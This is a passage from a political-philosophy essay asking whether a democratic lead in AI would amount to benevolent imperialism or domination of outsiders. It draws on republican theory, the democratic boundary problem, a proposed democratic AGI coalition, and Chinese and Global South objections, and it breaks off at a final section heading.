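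The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), proposed that weak states sign contracts letting outsiders help run particular institutions, such as a court or a fund for oil revenues. These arrangements would be legitimate because the state agreed to them, and not merely because they did good. That makes them much less imperial than what Ferguson had in mind, provided that whoever signs speaks for the country, since a dictator can sign without his subjects' agreement.

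Historians of political thought disagree about whether liberalism itself leads to empire. Uday Singh Mehta argues in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) that it tends strongly to, because liberals who measure every society on one scale of progress will mistake an unfamiliar society for an immature one. Jennifer Pitts argues in *A Turn to Empire* (2005) that Adam Smith, Burke and Jeremy Bentham all criticized European conquest. If so, Mill's generation chose to support empire when their principles didn't require it. Pitts seems to have the stronger case, since the passages quoted above show Mill suspending his principles to allow for British rule in India.

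Karuna Mantena's *Alibis of Empire* (2010) describes how British defenses of empire changed when the promised improvement didn't arrive. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, British thinkers increasingly blamed Indian society for resisting reform, and they began to defend empire as a way to protect that society from collapse. By Mill's test in *On Liberty*, the failure should have removed Britain's justification for ruling, but it led imperialists to look for another one.

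### Testing the paternalist argument

Without the language of barbarism, the argument has four premises:

1. A people would be better off under foreign rule.
2. The foreigners can know this.
3. The people can't achieve the same improvement on their own.
4. A benefit of this kind gives the foreigners a right to rule.

People would sometimes be better off under foreign rule. Almost any orderly foreign administration is better than a massacre. But foreign rule should be compared with the best alternative that foreigners could offer, including aid, trade and asylum, and not just with the worst local ruler. Colonial governments also often delivered much less than they promised.

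The claim to know what would benefit others is weaker, for reasons Mill gives. Foreigners can't easily tell how a measure will feel to the people who live under it. They depend on local informants, and they tend to trust the most submissive ones. AI might help, since it could translate and summarise the complaints of millions of people. But the rulers would still decide which complaints mattered, and so would be judging their own performance. In an election, people can tell a government what they want and also remove it if it won't listen.

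The premise that people can't succeed alone is most plausible where the state has collapsed, as in Ignatieff's cases, and much less plausible for a functioning country. South Koreans and Taiwanese won democracy in the 1980s and 1990s largely by pressuring their rulers themselves.

AI could make this premise much stronger. Mill thought outsiders should usually stay out because a people that loved liberty enough could win it. He made an exception when a people faced a foreign army, because defeat by a much stronger foreign power doesn't show how much they value freedom. An army of obedient robots would also break the connection between loving liberty and being able to win it, since no amount of courage would make the robots change sides. If Amodei is right about what AI will do for autocrats, dissidents facing it will have a claim to outside help that Mill should have accepted. However, helping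 a people is not the same as ruling them, and no autocrat has such an army yet.

The remaining premise, that benefit gives a right to rule, is the weakest of the four. A surgeon who knows that an operation would help you still needs your consent. Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonial rule is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. Kind rulers still leave those terms unequal. Anna Stilz, in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), emphasises people's interest in being able to see the institutions that govern them as their own. Foreign rulers could respect everybody's rights and still fail to meet that interest. Full political equality within a shared state might therefore remedy the wrong on Ypi's account, while Stilz's account could still support a people that wanted to leave.

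Defenders of benevolent rule can point to the Allied occupation of Germany and Japan after 1945, which many people think was justified. But the Allies had the right to occupy these countries because their governments had waged a war of aggression, and most of the occupation ended within a decade. If the Americans had kept governing western Germany indefinitely, Germans would have had a serious complaint even if they were governed well. Likewise, the duty to prevent a genocide may justify invading a country, but it doesn't justify ruling it indefinitely, even if the invader rules well.

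### How close the AI proposals come

Amodei's offer of AI benefits to countries that support the coalition is not a plan to govern them. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Anders Corr (2025), who publishes the Journal of Political Risk, takes the offer much further. He would first offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan, India and in the South China Sea. He then suggests that the benefits would be so large that democracies could also trade them for democratic reforms, or get Beijing to lift censorship voluntarily. He says the plan is possible if democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful AI.

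Asking a state to stop threatening its neighbours is ordinary diplomacy, but asking it to change its constitution in exchange for medicine is closer to paternalism, even if the change would be good. The Chinese government could refuse, so this isn't foreign rule. But if it did refuse, the people who went without the medicine would mostly be ordinary Chinese, whom the policy was meant to free and who, as Amodei points out, have no voice in what their government does. Democracies could avoid much of this problem by sharing medical advances unconditionally and bargaining with other things, such as chips.

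Using AI to defeat censorship looks easier to defend. Mill allowed a free country to give "the moral support of its opinion" to people struggling against their own rulers, and letting people read what they choose gives them more control over their lives. But democracies could also use the persuasive AI companions that Amodei warns about. Giving Chinese readers access to foreign newspapers helps them judge for themselves, while an American AI companion designed to turn them into democrats would not. Amodei frames his ban on mass propaganda as a limit on what democracies may do at home. Corr expects citizens to educate themselves about "the benefits of democracy", which seems to assume what they will conclude.

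Amodei comes nearest to Mill when he raises the possibility that autocracy "is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He compares it to feudalism, which became unworkable with the industrial revolution. He presents this as a stronger version of his position, without firmly committing to it. This stronger version would divide states into those with a full claim to independence and those without, as Mill's ranking of peoples does, but the fault would lie with the rulers rather than the people they rule.

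The claim that people living under autocracies would be right to reject them concerns their right to govern themselves, whereas the claim that foreign democracies may reject autocracies on their behalf concerns a right to decide how other people live. The comparison with feudalism supports only the first claim, because a system can become unworkable without giving any foreigner a right to abolish it.

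### Resisting an oppressor and ruling a people

Defenders of the coalition can reply that all this confuses resistance with rule, since neither defending Taiwan nor refusing to sell chips to the Chinese Communist Party involves governing anyone. They are right about both. On chips, they can also appeal to Mill, who thought that helping a government hold down its own people was too obviously wrong to need discussing. A chip embargo does harm Chinese people, because it also slows hospitals and factories, but a country can harm foreigners without ruling them.

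Defenders can add that members of Amodei's coalition would keep their sovereignty. That is probably enough protection for a country such as France or Japan, which has a strong economy and an elected government. It could negotiate the terms and leave if they became intolerable, and its citizens could vote out the ministers who agreed to them.

The assurance is worth less to a poor country. Amodei describes the coalition as an international version of his policies on AI regulation, jobs, medical approval and civil liberties, so members would take on many domestic commitments. Some of these, such as safeguards against AI surveillance, are plainly good for their citizens. But the more Kenya would lose by staying out, the less its signature shows that Kenyans agree with the terms. Krasner's contracts have the same problem.

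Formal independence didn't prevent foreign rule in the past. Burke told Parliament that the East India Company governed parts of India in the names of princes who were "absolutely dependent" on it. Mill treated direct subjection and "complete political ascendancy" as two versions of the same problem, because either lets a stronger country determine how a weaker one lives.

The reply fails most clearly for countries outside the coalition. Containing autocracies and disrupting them from within, as Amodei proposes, could be justified as resistance to oppression. But a coalition strong enough to do both reliably could also decide what sort of government replaced an autocracy, and only the coalition's own voters could overrule it. Burke and Mill both held that power over another people must end when its justification does. Amodei hopes democracies will gain a durable advantage, and he doesn't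 say what would end it.

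## The objection that a dominant democracy still dominates outsiders

Suppose a democracy wins a decisive advantage in AI but governs no foreigners, threatens nobody and shares its medical discoveries. The case against liberal imperialism wouldn't apply, because this democracy isn't ruling outsiders. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, would still object. They think it is wrong to hold such power over other people, however gently one behaves.

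Some people outside the great powers share this worry. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post by a writer who is neither American nor Chinese, asks why a non-citizen should expect to live better under American AGI than under Chinese AGI. Some replies pointed to the voters, judges and journalists who restrain the American government. Those restraints are real, but the writer cannot vote in American elections.

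### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, led the revival of the republican view. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced it to the Roman image of a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. The Romans thought such a slave was unfree, and Pettit agrees.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination more precisely as the power to interfere with someone's choice more or less at will. Interference means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions. If the employer happens to be tolerant, she can speak, but only with the employer's permission. Pettit thinks such power becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to basic liberties,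 such as where to live or whom to associate with. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. A state dominates people if it has uncontrolled power to interfere in their important choices, even if it never uses that power.
2. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could interfere in the important choices of everyone on Earth.
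3. In a democracy, citizens partly control this power through elections, courts and a free press.
4. Outsiders have no share in that control.
5. So a democracy with a decisive strategic advantage dominates outsiders, as an autocracy would.

American law could forbid attacks on peaceful countries, and courts could enforce it, so someone might object to the fourth premise. But Americans could repeal the law, and an Indonesian could do nothing to stop them. If a master's brothers hold him to a promise not to beat his slave, the slave is safer but still depends on what the family wants.

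Not every republican would accept this answer. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett counts power as arbitrary when no effective and publicly known rules constrain it. He doesn't require that the people under the power control the rules. On his account, a democracy that reliably followed public rules in dealing with foreigners would dominate them much less, even though they couldn't vote. This is the best argument that defenders of democratic leadership can draw from the republican tradition. It weakens as the democracy's lead grows, though, because nobody outside a state with a decisive advantage could make it follow its own rules.

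### Domination between states

Pettit extended his theory to international politics in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). He thinks a state should be "an internationally undominated, domestically undominating defender of its citizens' freedom". For example, Indonesians control their government partly through elections, so a foreign power that controls it takes some of that control away from them. It can do this without issuing any orders. In *The Domination of States* (2016), Gädeke gives the example of a country that drops a plan for free health care because it expects a stronger power to object.

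Lovett's theory also suggests that AI could make this worse, because it holds that people are more dominated the more they would lose by leaving the relationship. A Kenyan government that dislikes American terms can now look for Chinese loans, or the other way round. If one state had a decisive advantage in AI, Kenya would have no such alternative. The dominant party might also be a company. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation lets private actors dominate states, and a government that ran its hospitals and tax office on one company's AI would be an obvious candidate for such domination.

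Pettit makes an exception that defenders of a democratic bloc could use. As Gädeke explains, Pettit thinks every people has a claim against foreign domination, but a state itself has one only if it represents its people. Pettit says it would be "madness" to treat an oppressive state's freedom from outside control as an ideal, because that could license mass murder. On this view, Amodei's coalition could contain the Chinese Communist Party's power without wronging the Chinese state.

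Gädeke's reply to Pettit begins with a small country under a brutal dictator, next to a much stronger neighbour. Guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to build a free state, but they can do so only as far as the neighbour allows. So the neighbour was restricting the people as well as the dictator all along, because it limited what they could put in his place. By the same reasoning, a decisive American advantage over today's China would also be an advantage over any democratic China that came later.

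In exceptional cases, Laborde and Ronzoni would allow a breach of a state's independence if it reduced domination overall. Gädeke asks who would judge whether it did. If the stronger state judges for itself, it is already exercising the unchecked power that needs justifying. She would permit intervention under common institutions that the stronger state doesn't control.

Gädeke seems right about a permanent advantage, but less clearly right about emergencies. If a regime is massacring its people and the common institutions are deadlocked, a limited rescue is probably better than none. But a decisive strategic advantage goes beyond a limited rescue, because its holder can't have it over only one regime. An advantage that would contain China would also put Indonesia, India and Brazil at its holder's mercy, and even on Pettit's account their elected governments have a full claim against that.

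### Weak states are dominated already

One possible reply is that weak states are already dominated, so AI might change little. Kenya couldn't stop an American missile today, and it borrows from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States alone can block major decisions.

But an existing wrong doesn't excuse a larger one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) notes that theorists generally accept that domination comes in degrees. At present, great powers have rivals, and occupying even a poor country is expensive and often fails. Those limits give weak states some freedom to act, and a decisive advantage would remove those limits. Foreign domination can also strengthen domestic domination. Gädeke cites the German philosopher Rainer Forst, who describes people dominated by their own governments, elites or warlords, which in turn work with more powerful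 foreigners and partly depend on them. A dominant power that wanted easy cooperation might well prefer an obedient strongman to a parliament that could contest its demands.

A more philosophical version of the reply is harder to answer. The political scientist Keith Dowding points out that, for any person, some group of others could always stop her from doing something if they joined forces. If that counts as domination, everyone is always dominated and the complaint of domination is worthless. The encyclopedia calls this the problem of "cheap domination".

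Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that can interfere with you from one that might someday exist. Indonesia's neighbours could in theory unite against it, but no such alliance exists to dominate it. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, answers differently, drawing on Gädeke's later work to argue that domination requires power that rests on a robust asymmetry. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would easily meet both conditions.

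But Pettit's answer also limits the objection. Nobody yet has a decisive advantage in AI, so nobody yet dominates outsiders through one. For now, outsiders can complain only that the United States and China are exposing them to a risk of domination, and the strength of that complaint depends on how likely a decisive advantage is.

### A smaller chance of abuse

Even outsiders in a state's power have good reason to care how likely it is to abuse that power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a related objection to republican theorists, complaining that on their view anyone able to interfere with you dominates you, "no matter how the alien will might be disposed to restrain itself". As Pettit quotes him, he finds it odd to object merely because there is "some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". If an American government would almost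 never use its advantage against Indonesia, while a Chinese one often would, a theory on which the wrong is the same in both cases leaves out something important.

Pettit replies that you can worry both about the chance that a powerful agent will harm you and about being in its power at all. The second worry remains even when harm is very unlikely. Other republican works also take probability into account. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit want institutions to make people's protection as probable as possible, and in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) treats unfreedom as being subject to a risk of arbitrary interference.

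This rescues the theory, but it also concedes much to defenders of democratic leadership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American dominance carried a 5% chance of serious abuse of Indonesians and Chinese dominance a 40% chance. Both would put Indonesians in someone else's power, so an Indonesian who had to pick one should choose by the probabilities. Republicans would disagree with Kolodny's side only if there were a third option. Suppose a balance of power, in which neither country had a decisive advantage, also carried a 5% chance of equally serious harm. Someone who cared only about probabilities would be indifferent between that and American dominance, but a republican would choose the balance.

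Kolodny does object to some inequalities of power, but for a different reason. He thinks people have a claim not to be placed below others in a hierarchy, especially one that is lasting, wide-ranging and hard to escape. He also thinks only an individual can be someone's superior in this way, so it makes no sense to call a person inferior to a collective such as a state.

This could create a moral difference between the two kinds of dominance, even for outsiders. A dictator with an obedient robot army would put Indonesians beneath one man, whereas a democracy's army would belong to a collective. But the difference probably wouldn't be large. Each American would have a small say over how Indonesians live, while no Indonesian would have any say over Americans, and Kolodny also counts unequal power between individuals as a form of subordination. However, he limits his complaint to people in genuine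 relationships with each other, and it isn't clear whether strangers on opposite sides of the Pacific qualify.

### Who should have had a vote

So far the argument has assumed that Indonesians are outsiders. Perhaps the trouble is only that the democracy drew its boundaries too tightly.

Suppose Americans vote in a fair referendum to use AI to disable every weapon in Indonesia's armed forces, although Indonesia isn't threatening anyone. The weapons stop working and nobody is hurt. Was the decision democratic, given that Indonesians had no vote?

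Americans could say yes, because the people voted, but that assumes we know who "the people" are. Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that political philosophers had almost entirely neglected this question. Frederick Whelan explained in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) why voting can't settle it. To decide by vote whether Indonesians may take part in the referendum, someone must first decide who votes on that, and another vote would raise the same question again. Because of this boundary problem, some principle other than majority rule must settle who belongs.

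The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. That plainly includes Indonesians, but also Malaysians, Filipinos and Australians, whose security depends partly on how well armed Indonesia is. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argues that the principle reaches much further, because who is affected depends on which options are on the agenda and which one wins. Since the voters must be chosen before the outcome is decided, they must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

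Many people take this as a reason to reject the principle. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, pointed out that a woman's choice of husband greatly affects the men she turns down, but they don't get a vote on it. People affected by a decision may be entitled to consideration without being entitled to a share in making it. This objection is fair in the case of marriage, where the choice is hers to make, but much less convincing when one country disarms another, because Indonesia's defences don't belong to Americans.

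The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision coerces or binds. Arash Abizadeh used a version of it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) to argue that a state owes both foreigners and citizens a part in justifying its border controls, because the controls coerce both groups. On this view, Malaysians would probably lose their place in the referendum, since nobody is coercing them, but Indonesians would seem to keep theirs.

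David Miller's reply to Abizadeh, *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), makes even that uncertain. Miller distinguishes coercing people, which means forcing them to do a particular thing, from preventing them from doing one thing while leaving them other choices. He thinks border controls normally only prevent, and that prevention alone doesn't give anyone a right to take part in the decision. Disabling weapons looks like prevention too, since nobody tells Indonesians what to do and they can still farm, trade, vote and worship as before.

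But an army lets a country refuse other demands. Disabling Indonesia's weapons might not be coercion in Miller's sense, but it would make later coercion possible, because the United States could attach a threat to any demand and Indonesia couldn't resist. If Indonesians get a say only once they are threatened, they get it after losing the means to resist. So the all-subjected principle seems to support including them from the start, at least if the advantage is lasting.

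Giving Indonesians a vote might not free them from domination. There are about 340 million Americans and 285 million Indonesians, so if each country voted as a bloc, a measure that Americans supported and Indonesians opposed would still pass. Republican theorists would therefore want Indonesians to have protections that a foreign majority can't remove, as well as votes. Working out what those protections could be is part of working out what a dominant democracy would owe to non-citizens.

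### Forethought's case for a democratic coalition

A coalition of democracies would give more people a say than the United States would alone, though still only a small share of humanity. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

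The founders would also get physical safeguards against an American takeover. Each would hold a kill switch for the data centres and, if the technology allowed, part of an encrypted copy of the AI. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get trade, a share of the equity, and commitments not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought evidently doesn't think American promises are enough to protect Germany or Japan, yet Indonesia and Kenya would have only promises to protect their sovereignty. Like the subjects of a kindly master, they would depend on the goodwill of those with power over them.

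Forethought admits that its proposed group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the choice by citing feasibility, moral diversity and the risk of authoritarianism.

Its strongest argument is about feasibility. Pushing a reluctant United States towards global democracy might lead it to go ahead alone, so an official in London could reasonably settle for the coalition. That explains why excluded people might not get a say, but it doesn't show that they have no right to one. The argument also sounds worse coming from American officials, because their own government's refusal creates the obstacle.

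The argument from diversity is about orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Representing a hundred million people is already eight orders of magnitude more than representing a single ruler. The nine founders have a combined population of about 760 million, so including everyone else would add only about one more order of magnitude.

Counting each tenfold increase in people equally makes some sense if the aim is to include many moral outlooks, because the first thousand people consulted will add more new views than the next thousand. But this works best if each new person is drawn at random from humanity, and the founders are nine rich countries. None of them has a Muslim or Hindu majority, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The last tenfold increase would add most of the world's religious and political traditions, so it could easily matter more than some of the earlier ones.

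The logarithmic scale is a bad measure of who deserves a say. Taking the vote away from all women would roughly halve an electorate, a loss of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the Chinese Communist Party held fair elections among its roughly 100 million members and nobody else, it would achieve all eight of the orders of magnitude that Forethought thinks matter most. Each excluded person has her own complaint, and the complaints of seven billion people are no weaker because others already have a vote. Forethought offers the numbers as a point about diversity, so it isn't committed to these conclusions. But then it can't use the numbers to answer the complaint about fairness.

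Forethought also notes that neither arrangement would represent most beings with moral status, because most of them are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That is a reason to look for ways to represent them too, but it doesn't justify leaving out living adults who could be asked what they want.

Including everyone might make the world's new government more likely to turn authoritarian. This argument rests on a survey reported by Forethought, in which 64% of people across 24 countries said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% said so.

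This worry is reasonable, but the survey is weak evidence for it because its question was about how to govern one's own country. A man in Cairo who wants a general to run Egypt may not want a foreign general to run the world, and he may fear that more than a Dutch voter does.

People who hold such views don't seem to forfeit their say either. Democracies let citizens who favour military rule vote, and Forethought doesn't propose to exclude the 31% in the coalition's own member countries, who would number over 200 million if the figure applies to all nine founders. But it would exclude an Indonesian who opposes strongmen, because of what other Indonesians think. Democracies usually guard against support for authoritarian rule by putting some rights and procedures beyond the reach of a simple majority. A global project could do the same, and the coalition would need such limits anyway, since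 a third of its own public might favour a strongman.

### A wrong that comes in degrees

The republican objection refutes the claim that a fair election at home gives a democracy the right to hold everyone else in its power. In this respect, a dominant democracy wrongs outsiders in the same way as a dominant autocracy, and so does a democratic bloc that excludes most of humanity.

But democratic and autocratic dominance needn't wrong outsiders equally. If a president needs the agreement of a legislature, a court and several allies before disarming a country, his power is less arbitrary than that of a dictator who can do it alone, even though that country controls none of them. He may also be less likely to do it. Either difference could give an outsider a strong reason to prefer democratic dominance if some state is going to be dominant. She would still be preferring a lesser wrong, and anyone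 who wanted to impose it on her would first have to show that a world without a dominant state was unachievable or worse.

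## Chinese and Global South objections

The outsiders imagined so far live in Indonesia and Kenya, whose governments already belong to a Chinese alternative to American leadership. Both were among the 29 countries that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Many governments and scholars in the Global South, loosely the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, object to parts of the case for democratic leadership in AI. So does the Chinese government, which considers China a developing country. Some of their objections would be sound even if everything Amodei says about the Chinese Communist Party were true.

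### What Beijing proposes

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Because this principle covers every social system, a one-party state would have as good a claim to advanced AI as a democracy. The ministry lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but it opposes "drawing ideological lines" to keep AI from other countries.

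China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) offers developing countries joint laboratories, shared datasets and training, and calls for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed the body at the conference where the plan was released. Parwaz Radio's *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens* quotes his warning that monopoly and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

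The organisation soon had 37 members, listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include elected governments, such as those of Brazil, South Africa and Senegal, alongside Russia, Iran and Cuba. A Chinese estimate puts their combined population at nearly half the world's. The true figure is nearer 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people are Chinese.

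In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. That is about eight places per country per year across some 130 countries. Free software is probably worth much more to them. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argues that open models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2 give developing economies AI they can afford.

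When Amodei called in September 2026 for keeping chips from China, the country's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports both replies. Neither reply addresses his argument about what an autocrat could do with obedient machines.

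### Hypocrisy

The case for democratic leadership in AI rests on a prediction that democracies will use power with more restraint than autocracies. Critics who bring up colonial rule or the invasion of Iraq are disputing that premise, since the past conduct of democracies is evidence about how they will use power. Their objection is therefore more than a charge of hypocrisy, which wouldn't refute the argument by itself.

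Chinese critics also have newer evidence that concerns AI directly. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang 2026), published by Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government responded by telling its agencies to phase out the company's products. Amodei's case for trusting democracies depends on limits of this kind, which the elected government of the leading democracy refused to accept.

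In TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, China's defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin argues that letting AI affect decisions in war weakens ethical restraint and accountability. This is a reasonable worry about any army, including China's.

The charge is weaker when it concerns business. After American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce accused them of a double standard in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, but it named none. Even if the accusation is true, it is little evidence of how either country would treat a Kenyan.

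If past conduct is evidence, Beijing's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong counts too. The charge of hypocrisy can reduce outsiders' confidence in Washington, but it gives them no reason to trust Beijing.

### Rules made without them

In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group issued a statement on the global governance of AI. The group includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia as well as China, Russia and Iran. The statement called for a central role for the United Nations, respect for each country's laws, and help for developing countries to access the technology. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) likewise calls for AI that serves African development and for a stronger African voice in setting the rules.

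In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue open to every member state. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. About a week later, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and offered them American technology instead. The United States still joined China and more than 80 other signatories in endorsing the summit's voluntary declaration.

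Selling someone a product is different from giving her a say in the rules for it. The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang made a general argument of this sort in *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven'* (2006). He complains that Western political theory stops at the nation-state, because it explains how citizens should share power at home but treats the rest of the world as a place where nations compete for advantage. Zhao thinks a sound political principle should hold at every level. If having a say makes power legitimate among Americans, it is odd for it to stop mattering when Americans deal with Indonesians.

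Zhao's remedy is to revive the ancient Chinese ideal of "all under heaven", a single political order that treats nobody as foreign. William Callahan replied in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that this could produce a new hegemony with China at its centre. History supports his objection, since the old ideal had an emperor. But one can accept Zhao's complaint without accepting his remedy.

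Defenders of a smaller democratic group can reply that bodies that include every state are slow. In its 2023 initiative, China called for decisions by consensus, which could let any government that wants to use AI for repression block a rule against it. That risk is a serious objection to giving every state a veto, but not to consulting every state.

A more awkward reply for Beijing is that it proposes equality between states, not between people. Lesotho, with about two million people, would count for as much as India, with 1.4 billion, and Chinese citizens would have no vote over the government that represented them. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting, also asks whether the Shanghai organisation will bring real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Most members have little technical capacity of their own, so they may struggle to contest China's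 proposals.

Exclusion also limits what governments can know, and a seat at the UN won't help much with that. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against American chip controls, warns that secretive development will leave other governments, including American allies, less able to judge how close anyone is to AGI.

### Chips and models that can be withdrawn

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had imposed none. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court, but the episode showed Indians that a foreign company applying foreign law could disrupt one of their refineries.

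AI could make this kind of dependence much deeper, since a government that ran its public services on rented American models could lose those services all at once if Washington withdrew permission. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) cites experts who think Washington is undermining its effort to export American AI by making decisions about access to advanced models "on the fly".

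Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poorer countries may also lose bargaining power. Many have grown by selling cheap labour, in factories and increasingly in call centres and online services. If AI does this work, rich countries can bring it home, and poorer countries lose income just as they come to need foreign AI. The authors expect the gains to go mainly to the Global North and China, which they exclude from their definition of the Global South. On their account, a Kenyan call-centre worker could lose her job whichever superpower led in AI.

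China's open-weight models are a partial answer to the problem of dependence on foreign suppliers. Once a Kenyan university has downloaded one, nobody in Beijing can switch it off, and the university's engineers can modify it. This protects users better than a promise of continued service, and is an advantage over models that American companies run only on their own computers.

But the university still needs chips to run the model, and it will want the next version. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes open models as a chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express, says Beijing has also been considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. It adds that China has used its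 near-monopoly over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. It would be unwise to assume that China would never do the same with AI.

A government with two suppliers can threaten to switch, so it matters to other countries that neither the United States nor China can force them to choose. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft American letter telling 35 partner governments that they couldn't belong to both the American and the Chinese groupings. A Chinese spokesman responded that each country may choose its own partners, Wang and Lee reported for Reuters. That position suits China, but small countries would also welcome it.

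### Digital colonialism

Some scholars think "dependence" is too mild a word. Michael Kwet argued in *Digital Colonialism* (2019) that American corporations control software, hardware and networks in the Global South much as colonial companies once controlled railways and ports. The railways were useful, but they were built to carry minerals from the mines to the harbour. Kwet thinks poor countries similarly get services designed mainly to extract revenue and data, and never develop industries of their own.

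Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, look at how AI is made. Companies have tested systems on people in countries with weak legal protection, and poorly paid workers prepare the data. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyans were paid less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. Mohamed and colleagues want developers to treat people in such countries as sources of knowledge about what AI should do, rather than recipients of help.

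The comparison with colonialism has limits, because colonial powers took land by killing people, while nobody forced Kenya to use American software. The Kenyan labellers chose the work over whatever else they could find. But a bargain can be unfair even when both sides accept it, particularly when one side's poverty is partly a result of earlier conquest.

This literature offers little support for China's position. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias describe data colonialism, the continuous extraction of value from records of people's lives, and treat the United States and China as its two centres. If they are right, AI dominance by democracies would change who owned the data without changing much for the people it describes.

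### Sovereignty

The 2023 initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion in other countries or to intervene in their "social systems and social order". That contradicts Amodei, who wants democracies to supply information that autocracies can't block and to disrupt autocracies from within.

The principle of non-interference is weak as a defence of rulers, because it would protect the Chinese Communist Party from the Uyghurs' foreign supporters while leaving the Uyghurs exposed to the Party. But it also protects peoples, for the reasons Gädeke gives against letting a stronger state judge when to intervene. A Tanzanian who wants her government gone may still object if an American AI persuades her neighbours to remove it.

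*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows how Beijing uses the principle. Lin accused the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that funds democracy groups abroad, of subversion under the pretext of promoting democracy. He said that China never pursues hegemony and that all countries are equal. At the same briefing he praised Papua New Guinea for closing Taiwan's office there. Beijing sees these positions as consistent because it doesn't regard Taiwan as a country, though Taiwan's 23 million people might disagree. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan points to Taiwan's project to build a language model from its own data and minority languages. She doubts that Beijing would support it, even though Beijing often calls for cultural diversity in AI.

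China's surveillance exports are another difficulty for Beijing. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials read an opposition leader's messages, which Huawei denied. Selling equipment to a government that asked for it respects that government's sovereignty as Beijing defines it, but does not protect opposition leaders from surveillance. American sales to repressive governments are open to the same criticism.

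### Whether "democracy" names an alliance

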